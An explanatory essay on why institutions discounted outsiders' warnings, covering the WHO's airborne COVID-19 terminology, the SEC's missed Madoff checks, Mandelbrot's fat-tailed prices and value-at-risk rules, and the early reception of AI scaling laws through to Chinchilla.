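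Cost was probably the main reason the WHO avoided the word "airborne." N95s cost roughly ten times as much as surgical masks, and in spring 2020 even rich countries were short of them. The WHO also writes guidance for countries that could not have bought enough at any price. If it had called the virus airborne, health workers there would have learned that they lacked proper protection, and some might have sued or refused to work. Milton did not mention these consequences when he told NPR (2020) that the CDC had it "exactly right". The CDC recommended N95s but allowed surgical masks in a shortage, so scarcity did not require the WHO to deny the risk.

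The WHO also found it embarrassing to adopt a claim it had called misinformation. Jimenez and colleagues quote an unnamed adviser to a national government who privately wanted an approach that would "save face". That is weak evidence about the WHO itself, but its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, told Science magazine as she left in November 2022 that the WHO should have called the virus airborne much earlier.

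### New terms and old precautions

In November 2021, under Swaminathan's leadership, the WHO's science division began convening experts to agree on terminology. This time the group included Morawska, Milton and other aerosol scientists, and the engineer Yuguo Li was one of its two chairs. The work took more than two years, and one draft received 523 comments.

The result was the WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024), which four major public health agencies endorsed. The report accepted nearly all of the physicists' points about physics, including that exhaled particles come in a continuous range of sizes with no cut-off. It divided transmission "through the air" into "airborne transmission", in which a person inhales particles at any distance, and "direct deposition", in which particles land on the mouth, nose or eyes.

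The experts did not agree on what hospitals should do about spread through the air. They wrote that if small particles infect people at close range, a precautionary approach might require respirators, and perhaps special rooms, for everyone at risk, which would have legal, logistical and financial consequences around the world. The WHO therefore stated that the new terms did not mean full airborne precautions for every such disease in every setting. It is reasonable to separate how a disease spreads from which precautions it requires, because colds may also spread through the air and nobody proposes isolation rooms for them. For COVID-19 in hospitals, though, the WHO adopted the new description but left the old choice of masks in place.

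Some of the same scientists returned to that choice in January 2026. About 50 experts, including Greenhalgh, endorsed WHN's *Open Letter to WHO* (2026), which asked the WHO to make respirators the default in all health care, with exceptions where a local assessment of infection rates and air quality justified them. *WHO urged to make respirator masks the standard for workers* (Mahase, 2026) reported that existing guidance still let staff caring for COVID-19 patients wear either a respirator or a medical mask. The WHO replied that it was reviewing its infection-control guidelines and had to consider cost, feasibility and fairness in poorer countries. In the United States, an advisory committee to the CDC had drafted guidance that kept surgical masks for diseases that spread mainly over short distances, but the government abolished the committee in 2025 before the guidance was finished.

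The WHO has shifted its position further for settings outside hospitals. As late as 2022, its website described influenza as spreading through droplets and contaminated surfaces. WHO (2026) recommends against air purifiers in community settings in its guideline on influenza epidemics, because it considers ventilation preferable on a large scale.

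## Why did financial regulators and risk managers discount outsiders' arithmetic?

Between 2000 and 2008 Harry Markopolos, a fund manager in Boston, repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Bernard Madoff's investment business was probably a fraud. The SEC could have checked by sending a letter or two, but nobody there confirmed that Madoff's trades existed. Economists did check an older warning, from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. In 1963 he showed them that market prices make extreme moves far more often than their theories allowed. They mostly agreed with him about the extreme moves, but the profession and the banks went on using the old theories for decades.

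### A hedge too big for its market

Madoff ran a large share-dealing firm in New York and had chaired the NASDAQ stock market. He also managed clients' money, much of it collected from investors by "feeder funds". These funds described his method as a split-strike conversion, in which he would buy a basket of large American shares that followed the S&P 100 index, then trade two kinds of option on the index. A put option pays out if the index falls below a set level, so buying puts limits the loss on the shares. A call option pays out if the index rises above a set level, so selling calls brings in cash to pay for the puts but gives up any gain beyond that level.

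Suppose a fund buys puts that take effect 5 per cent below today's index and sells calls that take effect 5 per cent above it. If the market drops 15 per cent in a month, the fund loses about 5 per cent, and if it rises 15 per cent, the fund gains about 5 per cent. Between those limits the fund moves with the market. The options make the returns less volatile, but they cannot turn most of the market's losing months into gains.

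Markopolos came across Madoff because his employer wanted to copy Madoff's strategy and sell it to its own clients. He had managed a similar product, which lost money when the market fell. Markopolos (2009) told Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page summary of Madoff's results. The summary covered 87 months. The market fell in 26 of them, and Madoff reported losses in three. In August 1998 the S&P 500 dropped 14.6 per cent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.3 per cent. The correlation between Madoff's returns and the market's was 0.06, but Markopolos would have expected about 0.5.

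He then looked at the size of the options market. His presentation to the SEC's Boston office, preserved in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), used exchange data for 2 May 2000. Each option covered 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75, so one contract hedged $77,675 of shares. The 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts outstanding that day were enough to cover about $8 billion and $9.5 billion of shares respectively. Madoff claimed in his marketing material that he sold calls and bought puts to the full value of his shares.

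| Money in the strategy | Contracts needed of each kind | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% | 126% |

Markopolos estimated that the strategy held between $3 billion and more than $7 billion, while journalists investigating Madoff thought it held over $12 billion. At $3 billion the hedge was possible in principle, so the argument relied on other traders noticing if one customer held a third of the market. At $12 billion the exchange didn't have enough contracts for the hedge, even if Madoff had owned all of them.

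Madoff might still have bought his options privately from banks. Markopolos addressed this possibility in "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", the longer version he sent in late 2005, when he thought the sums were far larger. In finance professor Jayanth Varma's summary, Markopolos argued that trades of that size would have broken the banks' limits on dealing with any one party, and he asked the SEC to get confirmation from the banks' trading desks.

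Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, later simulated the strategy from December 1990 to October 2008. It earned 11.7 per cent a year with simple option prices and about five percentage points less with realistic ones. Madoff's largest feeder fund had reported 10.6 per cent. So Markopolos exaggerated when he testified that the strategy would have struggled to earn anything after costs. But no version of the strategy could have been as profitable as the fund reported with so little variation. The simulated returns had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 10.7 per cent a year, compared with the 2.45 per cent the fund reported.

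### Six complaints and no check

After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated the agency and reported his findings in August 2009 (OIG-509). Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told senators that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, counting Markopolos's several versions as one. The others included a letter from a respected hedge fund manager and e-mails in which another firm's staff had worked out that Madoff could not be trading the options he claimed.

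The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations. It came close to confirming Madoff's trades with an independent party several times, but never did.

| Period | The available check | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds which shares | Obtained them from Madoff instead of from the company |
| 2004–05 | Trade data from the brokers' association, NASD | Drafted a letter but never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
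| 2004–05 | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that the account showed no activity, and took no further steps |
| 2006–07 | Madoff's options positions on a given date, from NASD | Learned that there were none, and took no further steps |
| 2006–07 | Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

In the report, as the ABA Journal quoted it, Kotz called this "perhaps the most egregious failure" of the investigation.

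Kotz found no bribery and no interference by senior officials. He blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a focus on the wrong offence. The examiners in 2004 and 2005 looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker buys shares just ahead of a customer's large order. This was a familiar offence, and it would have explained how Madoff's profits could be real. Markopolos had himself suggested it as an alternative explanation to a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays old investors with new investors' money. He largely gave up the idea in 2002, but the Boston office still mentioned it when it passed on his warning in 2005. Two SEC offices also examined Madoff at the same time, unaware of the overlap until he told one of them.

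Markopolos had supporters in the SEC's Boston office. Ed Manion, a former trader, urged him on for years. Mike Garrity, a branch chief, spent several hours at a whiteboard with Markopolos to understand the case, and did. But Madoff was in New York, so Boston referred the case to the New York office, as the e-mail chain *Madoff Investment Securities* (2005) records. Garrity told Markopolos that if Madoff had been in New England, he would have sent inspectors in the next day.

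The New York enforcement staff first consulted the colleagues who had just examined Madoff. One of them, Lamore (2005), wrote in an e-mail the following Monday, "I don't believe that we missed anything." The investigators were getting advice from people whose recent work would look bad if Markopolos was right.

Markopolos made his own warnings harder to believe. In 2001 he told the SEC that it would never uncover the fraud on its own, asked about a reward, and offered to join an inspection undercover, with a disguise and a new identity. The Wall Street Journal described his 2005 file as a mix of detailed mathematics and material close to rumour. Time's *Harry Markopolos really did have the goods on Bernie Madoff* quoted that description and disagreed with it, while admitting that hindsight played a role. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, a defence of the New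 York branch chief who received the file, stressed that Madoff had fooled experienced professionals for years.

Kotz found that many private firms had looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and had kept their money away from Madoff, though they had no legal power to demand records. Markopolos described one of them to the SEC in a 2008 e-mail headed *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*. By his second-hand account, an investor asked Madoff for his trade tickets, compared them with the public record of option prices, found that none matched, and withdrew his money.

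Investigators caught Madoff misleading them in 2006. *Madoff Misled SEC in '06, Got Off* (Zuckerman and Scannell, 2008) reports that his firm then registered as an investment adviser. In November 2007, the SEC told his lawyers in a letter, *Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices* (2007), that it planned no action. Madoff used the earlier examinations to reassure hesitant investors, so the failed checks did more harm than no checks would have. The scheme ended only when clients in the 2008 crisis asked for more money than he had. *Red Flags Pointed Directly to Madoff* (Sequence Inc., 2012) reports that their statements showed about $65 billion, of which they had paid in some $18 billion.

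### Paying for tips

Kotz proposed that people with relevant experience review each tip before staff dropped it, that staff record their reasons for dropping it, and that examiners verify a sample of trades with outside parties whenever someone alleged fraud. In 2011 the SEC began to log tips from all its offices in a single system. Congress had gone further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which entitles informants to between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Outsiders can qualify because the information can come from "independent analysis" as well as from inside knowledge.

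In the year to September 2025 the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, nearly 19 per cent more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips under the whistleblower programme, of which two people sent some 12,000. The programme awarded just over $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275. Awards totalled $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*. These totals depend heavily on a few large cases and on investigations that began years earlier, so they are a poor measure of how many tips are sound. The figures suggest that the SEC's difficulty has shifted from neglecting a few warnings to handling a very large number, most of which must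 be false alarms or too vague to use.

### Mandelbrot's cotton prices

Mandelbrot worked at IBM's research laboratory and had no standing in economics. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), he studied changes in cotton prices, using daily figures from the early and middle twentieth century and monthly ones going back to 1880. The usual theory was that price changes followed the normal curve, the bell shape that describes people's heights. He found far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than the normal curve predicts.

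Under the normal curve, a daily fall of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. With 252 trading days in a year, one such fall is expected about every 14,000 years. A fall of more than ten standard deviations is nearly 40 million billion times less likely.

Mandelbrot proposed instead that the extremes follow a power law, in which the probability of a move larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. If α is 3, doubling the size of the move divides its probability by 2³, or 8. A market with this exponent that falls by more than 5 per cent in a day once every four years should fall by more than 10 per cent about once in 32 years and by more than 20 per cent about once in 256. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by 20.5 per cent in a day. Under a normal curve with a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, a fall that large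 would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe.

For cotton, Mandelbrot estimated that α was about 1.7. When α is below 2, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is infinite. A researcher's estimate of it never settles as more data are added, because sooner or later one enormous move outweighs all the earlier ones. The new theory of investment portfolios used variance as its measure of risk, and most of the statistical methods that economists used assumed a finite variance.

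One of Mandelbrot's practical objections was accepted quickly. The economist Sidney Alexander had published evidence that a simple rule of buying after a price rose by a set percentage and selling after a similar fall made large profits. Mandelbrot objected that prices often jump past the level at which the trader is supposed to act. When Alexander redid his calculation in 1964, most of the profit disappeared.

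### Cootner's objection

Paul Cootner, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reprinted Mandelbrot's article in a 1964 collection and added a reply. He admitted that economists had been ignoring awkward observations about extreme prices. But if Mandelbrot was right, he wrote, "almost all of our statistical tools are obsolete", and most past statistical work in economics was meaningless. He wanted much stronger evidence before discarding so much work.

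This demand is partly an argument from inconvenience, but it is also reasonable, since one set of cotton prices is thin evidence for rewriting a discipline. Economists did look for more evidence. Eugene Fama, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, tested the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index and in 1965 reported that Mandelbrot's description fitted them better than the normal curve did. Fama and Paul Samuelson also showed how to choose a portfolio when the variance is infinite.

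Interest in Mandelbrot's model faded in the early 1970s, according to *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a history of financial theory by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. MacKenzie treats infinite variance as a "monster", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's word for a case so awkward that mathematicians redraw their definitions to exclude it. Economists kept infinite variance out of their models by finding ways to describe extreme moves with a finite variance.

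Mandelbrot's critics had some evidence on their side. Under his model, monthly price changes should depart from the normal curve as much as daily ones do, because adding up such changes doesn't bring them closer to it. Researchers found that monthly changes in share prices were closer to the normal curve than daily ones. Later studies, with millions of observations, put the tail exponent for shares at around 3, which implies a finite variance. Mandelbrot was wrong about the particular formula, at least for shares, but right that the normal curve badly understates the risk of extreme price changes. Because his critics were right about the formula, it was easier to neglect his warning about the risk.

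Meanwhile, options traders came to rely on the normal curve. The formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 for pricing options assumes that price changes follow it. MacKenzie argues that such theories change markets as well as describe them. When Chicago's options exchange opened in 1973, its prices differed noticeably from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the formula and to trade on the differences, and by the mid-1980s actual prices fitted the formula closely. A risk manager who looked to the options market for evidence about extreme moves would have found prices that fitted the theory.

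The 1987 crash ended this agreement. Traders have since charged more for options that protect against a large fall than the formula implies. In Bernard and Boyle's data, the prices of puts 5 per cent below the market implied that shares would vary by about 20 per cent a year, while calls 5 per cent above it implied about 15 per cent. Most traders were probably responding to their losses, and they did not need to accept Mandelbrot's mathematics to do this. The price difference is also why Madoff's supposed strategy of buying the expensive puts and selling the cheap calls should have earned so little.

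### One number for the boardroom

In the years after the crash, banks wanted a single figure for the risk of everything they held, and many adopted value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 100. J.P. Morgan published its method for free in 1994 as RiskMetrics. In 1996 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common rules for banks, allowed large banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses.

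The simplest way to calculate a bank's VaR is to multiply the standard deviation of its daily results by 2.33, because the normal curve puts 1 per cent of days beyond that point. A $100 million portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent has a VaR of $2.33 million. VaR does not measure how large the losses are on the days that exceed it, so two banks can report the same VaR and run very different risks. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. For this portfolio, it would be $2.67 million under the normal curve. If losses follow a power law with exponent α = 3, the shortfall is α/(α−1), or 1.5, times the VaR, which gives $3.5 million. The chance of losing more than $10 million in a day also rises, from practically nothing to about once in 32 years.

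Supervisors knew the models were imperfect, and the 1996 rules made banks multiply their VaR by at least three. Critics thought this didn't address the main problem. The former trader Nassim Taleb argued publicly in 1997 that VaR gave managers false confidence. Daníelsson, Embrechts, Goodhart and colleagues (2001) told the Basel Committee in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that its models underestimated the chance of many assets falling together, and that VaR was a poor measure of risk when better ones were available, but the Committee kept it.

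In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance director of Goldman Sachs, explained losses at the bank's funds by saying that they had seen 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. His remark describes the model more than the market. After the financial crisis the Basel Committee first made banks add a second VaR calculated from a period of stress. In 2012 it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, and it adopted the change in January 2016. Many countries were slow to apply it, and the European Union and Britain postponed their main rules on trading risk until 2027 or later.

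The new measure is milder than it sounds because the Committee set expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent, which averages the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes. Under the normal curve this equals 2.34 standard deviations, almost exactly the old 99 per cent VaR. With a power-law tail of exponent 3, it is only about 11 per cent higher than the old figure. The requirements to use data from a period of stress and to allow more time for selling illiquid assets probably matter more than the change of measure.

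### Was there nothing better to use?

Cootner's reply suggests a simple explanation for the long delay. Mandelbrot told economists to stop using their tools but had few others to offer. For most values of α, his curves have no simple formula, and computing them in the 1960s was slow and expensive. An investment manager who accepted his whole argument would still have had to choose a portfolio. This explains much of the delay up to about 1970.

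The lack of a workable alternative explains much less of what happened afterwards. By the mid-1970s, statisticians had workable curves with fat tails and a finite variance. By 1996, a bank could calculate VaR from its own past results without assuming any curve, and some did. Expected shortfall needs only one more step, averaging the losses beyond the VaR. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen and colleagues set out the theoretical case for measures of this kind in 1999, after showing that VaR can rise when a bank spreads its risks. So for at least ten years before the financial crisis, the Basel Committee had a better option and did not adopt it.

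Money probably mattered more. A risk measure that accounted for extreme losses would have required banks to hold more capital, and a bank that adopted one alone would have looked less profitable than its rivals every year until the crash. The banks had also helped to design the rules and built their systems around value at risk (VaR). And people who ignore a warning about an event that happens once in 30 years may finish their careers before it happens.

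VaR has one advantage in that anyone can check it. Losses should exceed a 99 per cent VaR on two or three days out of 250, and a supervisor only has to count those days. Expected shortfall, an average of rare losses, is much harder to test, and in 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that no scoring method can reliably rank expected shortfall forecasts on their own. The Basel rules therefore still count the days when losses exceed VaR to decide whether a bank's model is good enough, although they use expected shortfall to set its capital.

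## How did AI researchers receive the early scaling laws?

Mandelbrot used a power law to show economists that prices jump further than they expected. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at two technology companies fitted power laws to the errors of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers called parameters. The errors shrank smoothly as the networks, their training data and the computation used to train them grew. If the trend continued, scale would matter more than the clever designs on which many academics had built their careers, and very capable AI might arrive earlier than most specialists thought.

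### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made a cruder version of this argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He observed that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster computers, and estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a person.

Moravec's calculation, which he posted online in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts from the retina. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggests 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS.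 Moravec extrapolated from past trends and expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the brain, since it assumes that all brain tissue computes at about the same rate for its size. His hardware forecast held up well, because a top graphics card for video games now does roughly 100 trillion simple operations a second, the speed he estimated for a working brain. But he did not estimate the computation needed to train a network. At 100 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic used to train the language model GPT-3 would take about a century.

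In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his view went against the orthodoxy of the 1970s. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The economist Robin Hanson raised a sharper objection in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked why, if the speed of the typical researcher's computer determined the pace of progress, one shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the rest. Twenty years later, OpenAI did something close to giving a few researchers supercomputers.

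### Fifty years of computing at Baidu

Moravec had an analogy and a trend, but no measurements of how learning improves with scale. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu supplied some in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They used about 50 years of graphics-processor time to train networks to translate, predict text, recognise images and transcribe speech, starting with a small sample of the data and roughly doubling it each time. For each sample, they looked for the network size that gave the lowest error.

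Hestness and colleagues found that in all four fields the error followed a power law once there was enough data. Theory had suggested an exponent of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. The team measured about 0.31 for image recognition, which requires about nine times as much, and 0.066 for next-word prediction, which requires about 36,000 times as much. Two quite different kinds of network had almost the same exponent for next-word prediction. Better designs lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper.

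Hestness and colleagues recommended the curves to engineers for finding faults, deciding how much data to collect and planning new hardware, and did not present them as a warning.

### Computing a loss for GPT-3

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes similar work at OpenAI with Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each about 0.7 of a word long, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30 nats. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 10.

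Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation. Changing the network's proportions by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of computation with little or no departure. The fitted formula is

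loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the total was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, which is roughly 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power 0.048 gives 1.482, and 2.57 divided by 1.482 is about 1.73. With a thousand times more compute, the divisor becomes 2.065 and the loss about 1.24.

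| Model | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

The curve is very shallow. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 10 per cent, and halving it takes nearly 1.9 million times the compute. Sceptics could cite the formula as proof that scaling was a poor investment, and enthusiasts as proof that progress would not stop. Which of them was right depended on how much ability a model gains when its loss falls by a tenth, which the formula does not cover.

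The last row of the table is also much less certain than the others. A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to almost zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own laws would contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute. They expected the trend to break at or before that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it that same spring. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a later OpenAI study, split the loss into a part that shrinks with scale and an "irreducible" part that does not, so the loss curve bends as the first part approaches zero.

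### Physicists among the linguists

Kaplan came to OpenAI from physics at Johns Hopkins University, and his background influenced the work. He and his colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without following any molecule. They hoped somebody would find a theory that explained the laws. Natural language processing (NLP) is the academic field that builds computer systems for handling language. Its researchers mostly designed systems, often with ideas from linguistics, and compared them on standard tests. The scaling laws barely depended on a system's design, so they left these researchers little to do.

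The OpenAI group and the Baidu engineers were therefore outsiders to academic language research, though insiders in machine learning. The OpenAI group also had sponsors at the company. Dario Amodei, then its research chief, guided the scaling work and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also co-wrote that paper.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer outside all of these institutions, published *The Scaling Hypothesis* on a personal website in 2020. The essay defended the idea, which Moravec and a few others had held for decades, that intelligence comes from simple learning methods applied at a large enough scale.

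### Branwen's account and its arithmetic

By Branwen's account, researchers greeted GPT-3 with little interest and much scorn. Google's researchers were too practical to gamble on scaling, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, believed it still had to discover the right algorithms one by one. OpenAI was free to make that bet because it had no hope of beating DeepMind with DeepMind's approach. In October 2020, five months after GPT-3's release, Branwen could not find a comparable model from anyone else with more than 17 billion parameters.

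Branwen also argued that nobody should take comfort when experts said human-level AI was far away, because they had failed to foresee GPT-3, rarely gave numerical predictions and seldom admitted their mistakes. Branwen challenged them to name the task or number that would change their minds.

The essay's best argument is that the last small reductions in loss could require most of what people call understanding. A model first learns spelling and common phrases, which appear everywhere and bring the loss down quickly. Harder things appear rarely. If a story says that Janelle ate ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, any reader notices the mistake, yet a model that always chose the right pronoun would improve its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Reasoning about causes or motives might lower it even less. Branwen had long doubted this argument, because a model might need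 more text than exists to learn from such rare signals, but changed position when GPT-3 worked.

Branwen's essay wrongly concludes that the loss halved, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3. The 3.3 figure is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, so it is in bits, while 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, which is also what Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for a model of its size. GPT-3's loss was therefore about 25 per cent lower than GPT-2's.

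The mistake exaggerates what GPT-3 had achieved, but correcting it strengthens Branwen's larger argument. Branwen asks what a further 30 per cent cut might bring, if a 50 per cent cut had brought so much. In consistent units, a thousand times more compute would cut the loss by 28 per cent, slightly more than the cut from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If the power law held, anyone impressed by that improvement had reason to expect another as large.

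### Seventeen per cent and forty-seven

Branwen judged the profession's mood from Twitter and from the silence of other laboratories, but some evidence points the other way. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants were struck that the model's abilities came merely from greater size and more data. Several expected the trend to continue. People who attend a workshop on GPT-3 are not typical of the profession, but the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference also gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award in December 2020.

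A later survey gives firmer evidence. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). One statement was that researchers could solve practically every important real-world problem in the field just by scaling up "established existing techniques", using no more computing power and data than might become available before 2100. Respondents chose agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

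In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, 17 per cent of respondents agreed, at least weakly, that scaling up established techniques with the compute and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47 per cent would agree, and no other question in the survey produced so large a gap between predicted and actual agreement.

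Of the 480 people who finished the survey, Michael and colleagues analysed the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those eligible. Nearly three-quarters worked in universities. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample but only 35 per cent of the membership of the field's main association, and 37 per cent of respondents had found the survey through Twitter. A more representative sample might give a different figure, but the difference would have to be large to make scaling a majority view.

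The statement was also extreme. A researcher could accept all of Kaplan and colleagues' curves and still doubt that existing methods would solve every important problem. In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems.

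So Branwen was right that most of the field rejected the strong scaling hypothesis, even two years after GPT-3. But "disdain" describes the loudest critics better than the whole profession, since most researchers thought the large models were a step towards AGI. Public argument is also an unreliable guide to opinion. By 2022 researchers heard so much about scaling that they guessed, on average, that nearly half their colleagues believed in it, though individual guesses varied widely.

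### Loss, ability and money

Critics of scaling had better arguments than Branwen's caricature of them suggests. One was that a lower loss does not necessarily bring better results on useful tasks, which Kaplan and colleagues had themselves said researchers needed to check. In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that text alone cannot supply the experience of the world that gives language its meaning. They pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which doubling the size of the largest models had recently raised the best score by only 1.5 points. They concluded that more hardware and data were "not the path forward".

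Brown and colleagues quoted this conclusion and answered it with GPT-3's results. Without any examples, GPT-3 scored 76 per cent on LAMBADA, against 68 per cent for the previous record-holder, a model a tenth of its size. That is roughly 2.4 points per doubling of model size, somewhat better than the critics' figure. GPT-3's score rose to 86 per cent when the researchers showed it some worked examples and presented each passage as a sentence with a blank to fill. The same change of format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so a model had to be large to benefit from it. The critics had extrapolated from the scores of models that were not shown what kind of answer the test required. GPT-3 still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some LAMBADA passages had also leaked into its training data, although Brown and colleagues found that this made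 a negligible difference.

Since then, larger models have taken over many tasks for which academics used to build separate systems. That counts heavily against the claim that scaling had reached a dead end in 2020. It does less to answer the survey's question, because companies now do much more training after a model has learned to predict text, and it is debatable whether that counts as an "established existing technique". The narrower point about loss also still holds, because a scaling law forecasts a model's loss, not which tasks it will be able to do.

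Another objection was cost. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train and that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. Critics thought such sums absurd for research, worried about the energy used, and feared that universities could not compete. The prediction that scaling would become unaffordable has so far been wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and by 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, largely on data centres. The critics were right, however, about who would control the field. In the 2022 survey, 82 per cent of respondents expected companies to produce the most-cited research of the next decade, and 74 per cent thought private firms already had too much influence.

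Cost also made the claim hard for academics to check. A mathematician could test Mandelbrot's analysis of cotton prices with a table of figures, but only a few companies could afford to train models larger than GPT-3 to see whether the curve continued.

### The Chinchilla correction

The most damaging criticism of Kaplan and colleagues' laws came from DeepMind, whose researchers had the resources to test them. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which used more than 400 models to study how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text.

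Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any additional compute to make models larger. By their formulas, a developer with a thousand times more compute should make the model about 155 times larger and use only 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow equally, in this case by about 32 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much text. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks.

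Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, OpenAI would have done better to spend GPT-3's compute on a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' table implied a model of several hundred billion parameters for the same compute. OpenAI had closely followed its scaling law, including the mistaken advice to enlarge the model faster than the data, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says led to large models such as GPT-3.

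There was an early hint of the problem. Hestness and colleagues had found that data needs to grow faster than model size, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that their own result was the reverse. But the two groups had used different networks and methods, so the disagreement did not show which was wrong.

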